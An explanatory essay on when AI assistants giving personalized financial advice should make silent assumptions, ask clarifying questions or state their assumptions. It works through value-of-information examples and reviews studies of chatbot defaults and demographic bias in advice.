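# When AI assistants should assume, ask about, or show the parameters behind personalized advice

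## What personalized advice depends on

Personalized advice, unlike general information, is fitted to one person's circumstances and aims. Doctors, lawyers and financial planners give it for a living. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people have also sought it from AI assistants, which are programs that use large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write text) to answer questions in ordinary language. Whether the adviser is a human or an AI, the right answer depends on many things about the person asking, and people rarely mention them all.

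Take an ordinary request: "Should I put my spare savings in a stock fund?" A stock fund pools the money of many investors and buys shares in many companies. Over decades such funds have usually grown faster than a bank account, but in a bad year they can lose a third of their value. Whether this person should buy one depends on at least the following:

- when they will need the money
- what debts they have, and at what interest
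- whether other savings would carry them through a lost job
- how they would take it if a third of the money vanished
- how willing they are to spend less now in order to have more later
- what stocks will return over the period, and what cash will return
- how fast inflation will eat into money left in the bank
- how much they care about leaving something to their children or to charity

Each item is a *parameter*, meaning a fact, preference, forecast or value judgement that a piece of advice depends on. A request is *underspecified* if it leaves out at least one parameter that could change the right answer. The savings question leaves out several such parameters, and almost any one-sentence request for personal advice is also underspecified.

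### Four kinds of parameter

The date when the user needs the money, their debts and their other savings are facts about them. Their tolerance for losses and willingness to wait are preferences. Expected returns and inflation are forecasts. How much weight to give heirs or charity is a value judgement.

Economists who model lifetime saving make most of the same distinctions. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated people who follow a chatbot's advice every year from age 22 to 89, and compared the results with the optimal plan from a standard economic model. The model's inputs include facts about the person, such as age, employment status and savings. Two numbers represent preferences: a discount factor, which measures patience, and a coefficient of risk aversion. The forecasts cover stock returns, wages, job loss and taxes, and come largely from US historical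 data and current tax rules.

A textbook formula that goes back to the economist Robert Merton in 1969 shows how a preference and a forecast meet in one answer. Under simple conditions, the share of savings to hold in stocks is

(expected return on stocks − return on cash) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

If stocks are forecast to beat cash by 4 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 18%, a person with risk aversion of 2 should hold about 62% in stocks. Doubling the risk aversion lowers that share to 31%, and so does halving the forecast advantage of stocks instead. An adviser who carefully assesses the client's attitude to risk but neglects the forecast can therefore still be off by a factor of two. The formula behind these figures also leaves out facts such as a credit card balance or a house deposit due next spring, either of which can be enough to decide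 what the client should do.

Value judgements are easy to mistake for preferences because both belong to the user, but value judgements also involve other people's interests. Risk tolerance is a preference about how the user's own life goes, and it can be partly checked against past behaviour, such as whether they sold in the last crash. There is no such check on how much a grandchild's tuition should count against a more comfortable retirement. It is also easy to answer that question without meaning to. Choukhmane and colleagues fault the chatbot for having retirees draw down too little of their savings, but they judge it against a model in which people value consumption. For a widow who wants her house and savings to go to her daughter, the cautious advice might be about right.

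### Who can supply each kind

Only the user has the facts, and most of them are cheap to state. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked people with professional experience in finance to rank 14 personal details by how much they matter for safe advice. For small investments the top five were income, savings, debt, family situation and age. (The list of 14 had no entry for when the person needs the money, which arguably belongs near the top.)

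Preferences can also come only from the user, but users report them less reliably. Few people have ever put a number on their risk tolerance, and their answer may change with the wording of the question.

Forecasts, unlike personal details, should come from the assistant. Someone who asks a chatbot about stock funds has no private information about the next decade of stock returns. Their guess will mostly reflect recent headlines, while the assistant can draw on a century of published data. Asking "What return do you expect?" therefore takes the user effort and does little to improve the advice. The assistant should instead state its forecast, so that a user with a firm view can replace it. Choukhmane and colleagues handled forecasts this way in the most structured prompt they tested, taking the personal details from each simulated individual and writing in the expected returns, taxes and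 pension rules themselves.

Forecasts about the user's own life are an exception. The user is much better placed to predict whether their employer is about to lay people off, or whether they will want to buy a house in three years, than anyone relying on a table of averages.

Only the user has the standing to make the value judgements that personalized advice depends on. An assistant that doesn't mention these judgements still makes them. For example, advice that ignores the user's heirs gives those heirs a weight of zero.

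### How many people ask, and what they leave out

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of US adults (49%) use chatbots. A fifth of all adults use them for medical advice, a fifth for diet and fitness (surely with some overlap), and a tenth for emotional support or advice. Pew's published list of uses has no item for money.

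The best source on financial advice is a Gallup survey. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those seekers, or roughly one adult in seven, had used AI tools. The survey sampled 5,075 adults aged 21 and over from a probability-based panel (The Commercial Record, *Adults Using AI for Financial Help But Few Trust It*, 2026), and only 3% had "a great deal" of confidence in AI's expertise with money.

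Other surveys give higher figures. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) put the share who had ever used AI for their finances or investing at 25%. Only 9% had made a saving or spending decision based on it, and 5% had made a specific investment. Choukhmane and colleagues found that 48% of their sample had used AI for financial advice or information within three months, but those respondents came from an online platform that pays people to take surveys, and they probably use AI tools more than most people. A fair estimate seems to be between a seventh and a quarter of US adults.

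Conversation logs give another view. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they themselves should do, with questions of the "Should I…?" type. Health and wellness made up 27% of those requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%, according to the University of Michigan's *People Are Asking AI Models for Life Advice. Is That Prudent?*

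In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, regular chatbot users ranked the details they would be most likely to mention when asking about a small investment. Income, savings and debt came first, as they had for the professionals. But people don't always include what they predict they will. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 952 people to write actual prompts and include whatever details would help. Their descriptions of their financial situations averaged 43 words, and only 34% contained a dollar amount. Only 6% of respondents mentioned liquidity, meaning money they could get at quickly, while 84% of the chatbot's answers did, mostly by recommending an emergency fund.

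These omissions matter more for some people than for others. Kempermann and colleagues had a language model grade the safety of chatbot advice on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with a full profile. GPT-5's answers to financial questions averaged 5.0 without a profile. With one, the same answers averaged 5.8 for users with few vulnerabilities and 3.2 for users with many, such as low income, debt and isolation together. Part of that spread comes from the grading instructions, which let the grader add a point for well-resourced users and subtract one for vulnerable users. But the instructions can't easily account for all of the drop for vulnerable users, which is nearly two points. When the prompt included five personal details, that drop shrank from about 1.9 points to 0.75. No human experts checked the grades.

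### Unclear requests and incomplete ones

A request can also be ambiguous. "Spare savings" might mean everything in the account, or only what remains after setting aside an emergency fund. Resolving that ambiguity is different from finding out about the user's debts.

*QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether language models ask for missing information, separates ambiguity from underspecification by the stage at which each arises. An assistant must first turn the user's words into a problem and then solve it. Ambiguity arises in the first stage, when the words fit several problems. Underspecification arises in the second, when the problem is clear but a value is missing. The paper illustrates underspecification with a math problem: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? The question has only one meaning, but nobody can answer it without knowing how many eggs she started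 with. *Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025) covers a wider range of unclear queries and similarly identifies two ways to resolve them: settling the interpretation or specifying the request further.

A missing value is harder to notice than an ambiguous request. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ambiguous request visibly has more than one reading, while an underspecified one looks complete. The user seldom knows what information the model lacks. *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, makes the same point about complex work in businesses. The model can fill the gap with a plausible value and write a confident answer. In a long conversation, a value adopted early then shapes the answers that follow.

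Huang and colleagues also define the degree of underspecification as the smallest number of further values that would guarantee a known answer, whatever those values turn out to be. An answer is known when every possibility consistent with the available information leads to it. In their guessing-game example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Guaranteeing an answer takes three traits (gills, eggs and feathers), although the question about gills is enough if the animal is a shark.

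Advice often works this way. In the worst case, answering the savings question requires every parameter on the list, but "I need it for a deposit in March" settles it at once. The analogy fails when advice depends on a forecast, because some set of questions always leads to certainty in the puzzles, while no number of questions to the user will reveal what stocks are going to do.

### Assume, ask or show

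An assistant that lacks a parameter can do three things. It can make a *silent assumption*, as in "Yes, a low-cost stock fund is a good choice," which assumes a long horizon and no expensive debt. It can ask a *clarifying question*, such as "When will you need this money?" Or it can make a *stated assumption*, as in "If you won't need the money for ten years and have no card debt, yes."

Assistants also combine assuming, asking and showing. They commonly answer first and invite correction, so the user gets something useful at once and can add details later. Another approach is to ask a question that includes the likely value, as in "I'd take ten years as your horizon. Is that right?" The user only has to confirm or change the value, though the suggestion may sway the reply. A third is to give a *conditional answer*, with different advice for different values, and let the user pick the case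 that fits.

Kempermann and colleagues reproduce a chatbot's answer that combines two of these. The user had asked whether to invest or save a small inheritance. The chatbot said to keep the money safe if the user would need it within two or three years, and to invest it if they wouldn't need it for five or more and had an emergency fund and no high-interest debt. It ended by inviting the user to share the amount, any debts and upcoming expenses. The answer is sensible as general guidance, and it scored 5 out of 7.

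The researchers then compared the advice with the profile of a delivery driver with two children, an unstable income of $18,000 a year, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt. They objected to the first step, which was to put the whole sum in a savings account earning about 4% while his card charged more than 20%. On $3,500, that difference costs at least $560 a year. This objection seems a little harsh, since the second step was to pay off expensive debt, and a few weeks' delay would cost him perhaps $50. Their stronger objection was that he had to read about Treasury bills, ladders of certificates of deposit and several types of retirement account to find the advice that applied to him, even though his profile describes him as avoiding complicated platforms.

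A conditional answer spares the user a question but leaves him to work out which part applies to him. Asking this man about his debts could have shortened the reply to one line telling him to pay off the card. A human financial adviser might have been legally required to ask. For a chatbot, whether the question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the user's answer is to change the advice and how much that change would benefit him.

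## When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to put a number on a question. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) covered when it pays to run an experiment before choosing, and Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) is the other standard source. The number is the *value of information*, meaning the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it:

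value of a question = Σ [P(answer) × value of the best choice given that answer] − value of the best choice now

The formula sums over the possible answers because the assistant doesn't yet know which one the user will give. For each answer, the assistant estimates how much the best advice would help and weights that benefit by how likely the answer is. It should ask the question if the total exceeds the expected benefit of the best advice it could give without asking by more than the burden of asking.

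*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for assistants built on language models. At each turn, the assistant scores every candidate question by its value minus a penalty for asking. It asks the highest-scoring question if that score is above zero, and otherwise gives its answer.

Leaving aside the burden of asking, a question never has negative value, because the assistant can ignore the reply. But its value is often zero. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, a question whose answer changes nothing about the system's beliefs, permissions or options has no informational value, although asking may still be polite. An answer that does change beliefs still has no value if the best advice stays the same. For example, asking savers which of hundreds of banks they use removes plenty of uncertainty, but the answer has no bearing on whether they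 should buy a stock fund. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to systems that choose the question expected to reveal the most about the user.

### The saver's question worked through

Suppose the only parameter missing from the savings request is whether the user will need the money soon. The assistant estimates a 0.3 chance that they will. The numbers below are ratings, from 0 to 100, of how well each choice turns out for the user.

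| | Doesn't need the money soon (0.7) | Needs it soon (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock fund | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Savings account | 60 | 80 | 66 |

The stock fund scores 0 for someone who needs the money soon, because they may have to sell just after a crash. The savings account scores only 60 for the long-term saver, who misses years of growth but loses no money.

If the assistant has to answer now, it does best to assume, without saying so, that the user can wait, and to recommend the stock fund (70 against 66). Three in ten users then get the worst outcome in the table.

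Now suppose the assistant asks, and the user's answer is always right. Seven times in ten the assistant recommends stocks and the user gets 100. The other three times it recommends savings and the user gets 80. The average is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94, so the question is worth 94 − 70 = 24. No question about timing can be worth more than 24, since this one removes all the uncertainty.

The whole gain goes to the 30% of users who need their money soon (0.3 × 80 = 24). The other 70% make the effort to answer the question but get the same advice they would have got without it.

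### Why questions pay only in a middle range

The value of the question depends heavily on the probability the assistant starts with. The last column of this table assumes that users answer wrongly 10% of the time because they misread the question or misjudge their own plans.

| Chance the user needs the money soon | Best advice without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Value if 10% of answers are wrong |
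|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Stocks | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.10 | Stocks | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.30 | Stocks | 24.0 | 18.8 |
| 0.33 (one in three) | Either | 26.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.60 | Savings | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.90 | Savings | 4.0 | 0 |

A question is worth most when the probability that savings suit the user better is one in three, because that is where the best advice switches from stocks to savings. The switch comes before 50%, where the assistant is least sure about the user, because wrongly recommending stocks loses the user 80 points, while wrongly recommending savings loses only 40. An assistant that asks only when it's most uncertain about the user will therefore ask in some of the wrong cases.

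Wrong answers reduce the value of asking by a larger percentage than the error rate. At a probability of 0.3, an error rate of 10% cuts the value from 24 to 18.8, a loss of over a fifth. At 0.02, the same error rate eliminates the value, because an answer of "soon" raises the assistant's estimate only from 2% to about 16%. That is still well under one in three, so the assistant should recommend stocks anyway.

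Doctors have reasoned this way about medical tests for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between them. A guide from the National Academies Press gives the example of a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 76% would treat this patient after either result, so the test wouldn't affect the decision.

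The burden a question places on the saver narrows the range further. If that burden is 10 points, a question that gets a perfect answer is worth asking only when the probability is between 12.5% and 75%. If the burden is more than 26.7 points, the assistant should never ask.

Higher stakes usually strengthen the case for asking, but not always. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an AI agent that can act on a stored memory, check it first, or decline to act. The paper proves that an imperfect check is useless when the stakes are low, because the agent should simply act, and can also be useless when they are very high, because even a reassuring result leaves too much risk. If the memory has a one-in-five chance of being false and the check is right 90% of the time, checking can help only when a mistake would be between about 1.4 and 37 times as bad as declining. A mistake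 about a drug allergy is plausibly above that range, so an adviser who has only the user's hazy recollection should send them to their medical records instead of asking again.

People follow some of this logic without calculating. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, had about 120 participants imagine receiving instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rate how likely they were to ask which cabinet. The ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two cabinets instead of one, but did not rise further with three. Participants were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, though by less than one might expect.

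### Horvitz's account of acting and asking

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this reasoning to software assistants in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. It described LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted this and, based on that estimate, did nothing, asked, or drafted the appointment without asking.

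Each option has two possible outcomes, depending on whether the user wants the service. The expected utility of acting is

p × (utility of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when the user doesn't)

and the formulas for doing nothing and for asking have the same form. On a graph with p along the bottom, each option is a straight line. Acting does best when the user wants the service and worst when they don't. Asking is a flatter line, because an unwanted question annoys people less than an unwanted appointment, but a needless question before a wanted appointment wastes a little time. If asking is cheap enough, its line is the highest one in the middle of the graph. That gives two thresholds, and the program only has to check which side of each one its estimate falls on.

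The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone who is concentrating on other work, so LookOut should require more confidence before opening one. A user in a hurry loses more if LookOut fails to help, so it should open the window at a lower level of confidence.

Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. An assistant can do the same with the savings question by telling the user to leave the money in a savings account until they know when they'll need it. A long-term saver who follows that advice misses a few weeks of expected growth, but no saver is exposed to a market crash.

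### Asking compared with showing

Instead of asking, the assistant can give a conditional answer: "If you'll need this money in the next few years, use a savings account. Otherwise, buy a low-cost stock fund." Long-term savers get the same advice as before. People who need the money sooner each gain 80 points if they notice the condition and apply it. If q is the chance that they do, the conditional answer is worth 24q points.

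With q at 0.8, showing the condition is worth 19.2. Asking is worth 24 if every answer is accurate, so it is better than showing only if the burden of answering exceeds the burden of reading the condition by less than 4.8 points. If 10% of answers are wrong, asking is worth 18.8, and showing is better even when the burdens are equal. This last comparison is a little unfair to asking, because people who are wrong about their own plans will also misapply a written condition, though people who misread the question might have understood the condition.

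The figure of 24q is also correct only if no long-term saver mistakenly follows the warning. Each one who does loses 40 points, so if 5% of them do, the conditional answer is worth 1.4 points less.

Advice gets harder to use as its conditions multiply. A single condition adds only a sentence, but six parameters with two values each produce up to 64 cases. Although many of those cases would share the same advice, the user still has to find their own, as the delivery driver in the study by Kempermann and colleagues did. A question avoids this because the user sees only the advice that follows from their answer.

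Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people make much the same trade-off. In another experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there were. Participants could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. Those who didn't know the customer's taste tended to list all the drinks when there were four, but were more inclined to ask when there were eight.

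### Answering first and accepting corrections

An assistant can also recommend the stock fund and wait for the user to object if, say, they need the money for a deposit in March. That way, only users with something to correct have to make any effort. Suppose that writing a correction takes effort worth 5 points, the same as answering a question, and that 80% of the users whom the default would harm speak up before acting on it. Then 24% of all users write a correction and each gains 75 points after subtracting the effort, for an average of 18 points across all users. Asking everyone is worth 24 − 5 = 19. If 90% speak up, waiting for corrections is worth more than asking, at just over 20.

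Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this option into their system, which estimates the value of asking and of acting and picks the higher. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions. In one version, the assistant's first answer was final. In another, a simulated user corrected any answer that missed the intended meaning. When corrections were possible, the system often estimated that a question would add nothing. In a comparison using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, it was the only method that asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall once corrections were allowed.

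That simulated user knew what they meant and could tell when an answer missed it. People seeking advice often can't tell when an answer is wrong for them. A person with credit card debt may not know that the debt affects whether they should buy a stock fund, so they have no reason to object when the assistant recommends one. Corrections therefore work much better for misunderstood requests than for parameters the user never thought of. Stating the assumption helps, because "if you have no card debt" shows the user what to correct.

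### Decisions that users can't undo

The figures for corrections apply only when the user objects before acting. A user who finds the mistake afterwards also has to undo what they did. If undoing it loses 20 points, the value of the correction route in the example falls from 18 points to about 13. If it loses 80 points, the value falls to zero, because the loss cancels the entire gain from the better advice.

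Most savers can sell a stock fund within days and lose little unless the price has dropped. Someone who uses their savings to buy an annuity (a contract that pays an income for life in return for a lump sum) usually can't get the lump sum back after a short cancellation period. A question about timing may be worth 24 points in both cases if the payoffs are the same. But with the annuity, the assistant can't rely on correcting a wrong assumption later, so it has to either ask about timing or show what it assumed.

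*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) likewise defines reversibility in terms of cost. An action is reversible within a budget *k* if the agent can undo its possible outcomes at a cost of at most *k*. The paper suggests that an agent that finds no acceptable budget can turn to a human before acting.

Environmental economists reached a related result in the 1970s. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest that a landowner could clear for farming. Farming has a known return, but nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. If the owner waits, clearing the forest will be worth 140, and keeping it will be worth 320 if it proves valuable or 60 if it proves ordinary. Only an owner who waits can choose correctly in both cases. Quasi-option value is the owner's expected gain from waiting to find out.

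Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this value has the form

E[max(value of clearing, value of keeping)] − max(E[value of clearing], E[value of keeping])

where E stands for the expected value. This is the value of perfect information again, under the condition that the owner hasn't yet committed. Fisher stressed that both parts are necessary. Postponing a choice is valuable only if the owner will learn something in the meantime, and learning is valuable only if the owner can still choose. An assistant that asks about the user's plans after they have signed the annuity contract gains nothing for that decision.

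Assistants should sometimes give advice without delay even when a decision is permanent. According to the OECD, delay gains nothing when more information can't resolve the uncertainty. Asking a saver what the stock market will do is a clear example. Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD's example is global warming, which continues while governments wait for better science. Someone seeking advice might lose a job offer that expires tonight.

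Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that the original argument relied on the assumption that information would arrive with time, whatever the landowner decided. But an assistant learns nothing about a user by waiting, so it has to ask, or give a provisional answer and see how the user reacts. When a decision is permanent, this favours asking a question or suggesting a small reversible step, such as leaving the money in savings for now, over refusing to advise.

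### Where the numbers come from

The figures in the savings example are all assumptions, and the results can be sensitive to them. The stock fund's score of 0 for people who need their money soon is harsh, since the market doesn't crash in most years. If that score is 40, the stock fund's expected value rises to 82 and the value of a perfect answer falls from 24 to 12. The chance of needing the money soon at which the advice switches rises from one in three to one in two.

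Outcomes are also harder to put on a single scale than the table suggests. Tsvilodub and colleagues say there is "no obvious common currency" for comparing a long-winded answer with a broken door, because one wastes time and the other may be permanent. An assistant giving advice has the same problem when it must weigh half a minute of typing against a small chance of financial hardship.

The assumed cost of a question can by itself determine whether asking is worthwhile. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot that has failed at a task and can either try a repair or ask a human what went wrong. The right repair has a cost of 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question has a cost of 3. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80% accuracy the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Acting becomes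 the better choice at 59% accuracy. If the cost of a question is 1, the robot should ask unless its accuracy is above 82%. At a cost of 6 that threshold drops to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

Dong and colleagues treated every question as an equal burden on the user, so a tenth question counted no more than the first. They call this a first approximation and say that measuring mental effort properly is an open problem. Studies of real users have since produced some figures, which a later section covers. Dong and colleagues also warn that questions can draw out sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, which a measure of time and effort doesn't account for.

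Their results suggest that the probabilities are a weak point too. In a guessing game that mixed animals and medical diagnoses, the method did better than its rivals when the penalty for each question was small. At the largest penalty they tried, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method shouldn't average below 0, because it would ask a question only when the expected benefit exceeded the penalty. The model's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably wrong. Dong and colleagues did find that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

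The user has to answer the question and bears most of the consequences of a mistake, so there is a good case for letting the user set the terms of the assistant's calculation. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or choose how sure the program had to be before it asked or acted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set the penalty for reading and writing messages, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to work within the effort that users choose to spend. Few people will want to fill in a table of utilities before asking about their savings, but a user who says "just give me a quick answer" has already indicated that they want few questions.

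Rough numbers are often enough to decide whether to ask. If the choice concerns $20,000 and the question takes fifteen seconds to answer, asking is better under almost any plausible payoffs, unless the assistant is already nearly certain of the reply. An assistant that skips the arithmetic still makes assumptions about payoffs and probabilities. Horvitz observed that a designer who simply picks a threshold has implicitly assumed a set of utilities. Likewise, with the payoffs in the first table, telling every saver to buy the stock fund makes sense only if fewer than one in three will need the money soon.

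## What assistants assume when they say nothing

When an assistant assumes a value without saying so, the value may come from what the model learned about typical users in training, from cues in the prompt, from memory of earlier conversations, or from accounts the user has linked. The value may never exist as a number, in which case researchers have to infer it from the sort of person the advice would suit.

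### The typical user

Much writing about investing is for people with a job, some savings and decades until retirement. A model trained on it will presumably give advice that suits such people unless the user says otherwise.

An experiment on models from 2024 suggests who this person is. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to suppose they were individual investors and fill in a seven-question investor assessment form published by the broker Charles Schwab. Each model did this 100 times, then again with a few words added to describe the investor. The table gives average scores for risk tolerance. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

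| Description of the investor | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Some investing experience | 24.7 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Average wealth | 19.2 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

Each model had its own default investor. GPT-4o's was "moderately aggressive" on Schwab's scale, and the other two were "moderate". Going by the scores, all three investors had at least average wealth, and they had probably invested before. The models gave an investment period of under three years in only one of the 300 runs.

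A beginner who doesn't mention being a beginner may therefore get advice meant for someone else. But the form accounts for part of the gap between beginners and the rest, since two of its five risk questions ask about investment knowledge and past holdings. Filling in a form as an imaginary investor also differs from advising a real one.

Even an accurate average can suit almost nobody. If half of savers need their money next year and the other half in thirty years, advice for someone with fifteen years to wait is wrong for all of them.

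### What the defaults do over a lifetime

The fullest evidence on newer models is the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues. Their 952 respondents each wrote three prompts: one describing their situation, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest their savings. The researchers also created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with nothing saved. Each year, the simulation went through the same steps for every one of them:

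1. It drew a set of prompts from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status.
2. Wherever the prompts mentioned a figure such as income or savings, it put in the simulated person's own.
3. GPT-5.2 answered with written advice, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned that advice into dollar amounts.
4. The simulation drew the year's pay, job changes and market returns, and moved on to the next year.

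GPT-5.2 had to fill in the many details that respondents left out. By a keyword count, only 35% of respondents mentioned income when describing their situation, and 30% mentioned retirement. One respondent wanted to put money "into something that will make me money in the future".

The advice was still mostly good. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Among the simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year, nearly all came to own stocks, mainly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Their share in stocks averaged about 65% and fell after age 45. This is broadly what the standard economic theory of lifetime saving recommends, and closer to it than what most respondents were doing on their own.

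The comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes people follow advice perfectly for decades, which few do. When the researchers applied a single year's advice to the respondents' real finances, stock ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points and the average share in stocks by about 5. Still, for someone who would otherwise keep everything in a current account, the usual unstated assumption may do more good than harm.

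Choukhmane and colleagues then inferred which preferences would justify the advice. They solved their economic model for thousands of combinations of patience and risk aversion, and picked the one whose results best matched the savings and stock holdings GPT-5.2 had recommended. Its risk aversion was ordinary, at 5.3, and its discount factor was 1.034.

A discount factor of 0.96 means a person values enjoyment a year from now at 96% of the same enjoyment today. Economists normally expect a figure slightly below 1. At 1.034, a person prefers to have enjoyment later, and values enjoyment thirty years away 2.7 times as much as the same enjoyment today. Simulated workers in their early sixties had $2.1 million on average and spent about $53,000 a year. Gemini 3 Flash (1.054) and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra (1.032) gave similarly patient advice, so the pattern isn't limited to one model.

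Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the advice may recommend high savings to compensate for people's tendency to save less than advisers tell them to. That would be an assumption about the user's willpower, and a disciplined saver who followed the advice exactly would give up a good deal of spending.

Much of the advice also followed rules of thumb. Of the recommended saving rates, 31% were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the recommended amounts were multiples of $5,000. In retirement, over 98% of withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, which matches a popular rule for making money last. A rule like this replaces several parameters at once. An 85-year-old can usually afford to withdraw a larger share than a 66-year-old, because the money has fewer years to last, but a flat 4% rule sets the same rate for both.

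The assumptions also vary from run to run. When the researchers sent the same prompt through the whole process five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and recommended annual spending had one of $3,220. Two users with identical finances who type identical words can get noticeably different advice without knowing it.

### Cues in the prompt

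Some guessing from cues is reasonable because the user has written something relevant to the decision. In the simulation, when prompts mentioned inflation or a recession, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding about 2 points less in stocks. When prompts showed signs of financial hardship, it recommended a saving rate about 10 points lower.

Guesses about the user's identity are harder to defend. To see how advice differed between groups, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with prompts from one group at a time, keeping every pay rise, job loss and market return the same.

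| Whose prompts | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | 2.9 points less in stocks |
| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | 1.6 points less in stocks |
| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | 4.3% less in accumulated savings |

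These gaps could come from what people wrote or from what the model assumed about the writer. To separate the two for gender, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. Prompts written by women and labeled female led to 1.50 percentage points less in diversified stock funds that year than prompts written by men and labeled male. The wording accounted for 0.96 points of this difference, or about two-thirds, and the label for the other 0.54.

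The two-thirds isn't necessarily unfair, because women wrote more about debt and safe accounts, men wrote more about stocks, and advice should respond to what people write. But a man and a woman with the same finances might also describe them differently because one is more confident about investing. In that case, the assistant could narrow the gap by asking both the same questions about debts and timing.

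The remaining third is harder to excuse, because "I am a woman" contains no information about her debts or when she needs the money. The model may be using gender as a rough guide to risk tolerance or job security, or repeating a stereotype. Half a percentage point is small for one year's advice, but it probably adds up if it recurs every year. Stating the user's race had no detectable effect on the share in stock funds. Choukhmane and colleagues warn that developers may have trained models to treat explicit statements of race carefully, and that names or dialect could still make a difference.

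Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested those subtler cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, signalling race through a first name, African American dialect, a previous conversation or an outright statement. The right answer never depended on race. A typical salary question gave the job, the city and the applicant's qualifications, and asked what starting pay to request.

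The type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. The changes in the answers were almost identical when the same type of cue signalled a Black user and a White user (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar when two different types signalled the same race (0.66). In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues indicated racial gaps in opposite directions. A developer who tests a model using names alone could therefore find no bias, even if the model answers differently when people write in dialect.

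Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2's guess made no detectable difference to its health and legal answers, but its salary figures differed by about $1,200 between users it guessed were Black and users it guessed were White. The reading level of the prompt also had a small effect, with each extra school grade shifting GPT-5.2's salary figure by about $250. A user's writing style can therefore act as a parameter in the advice.

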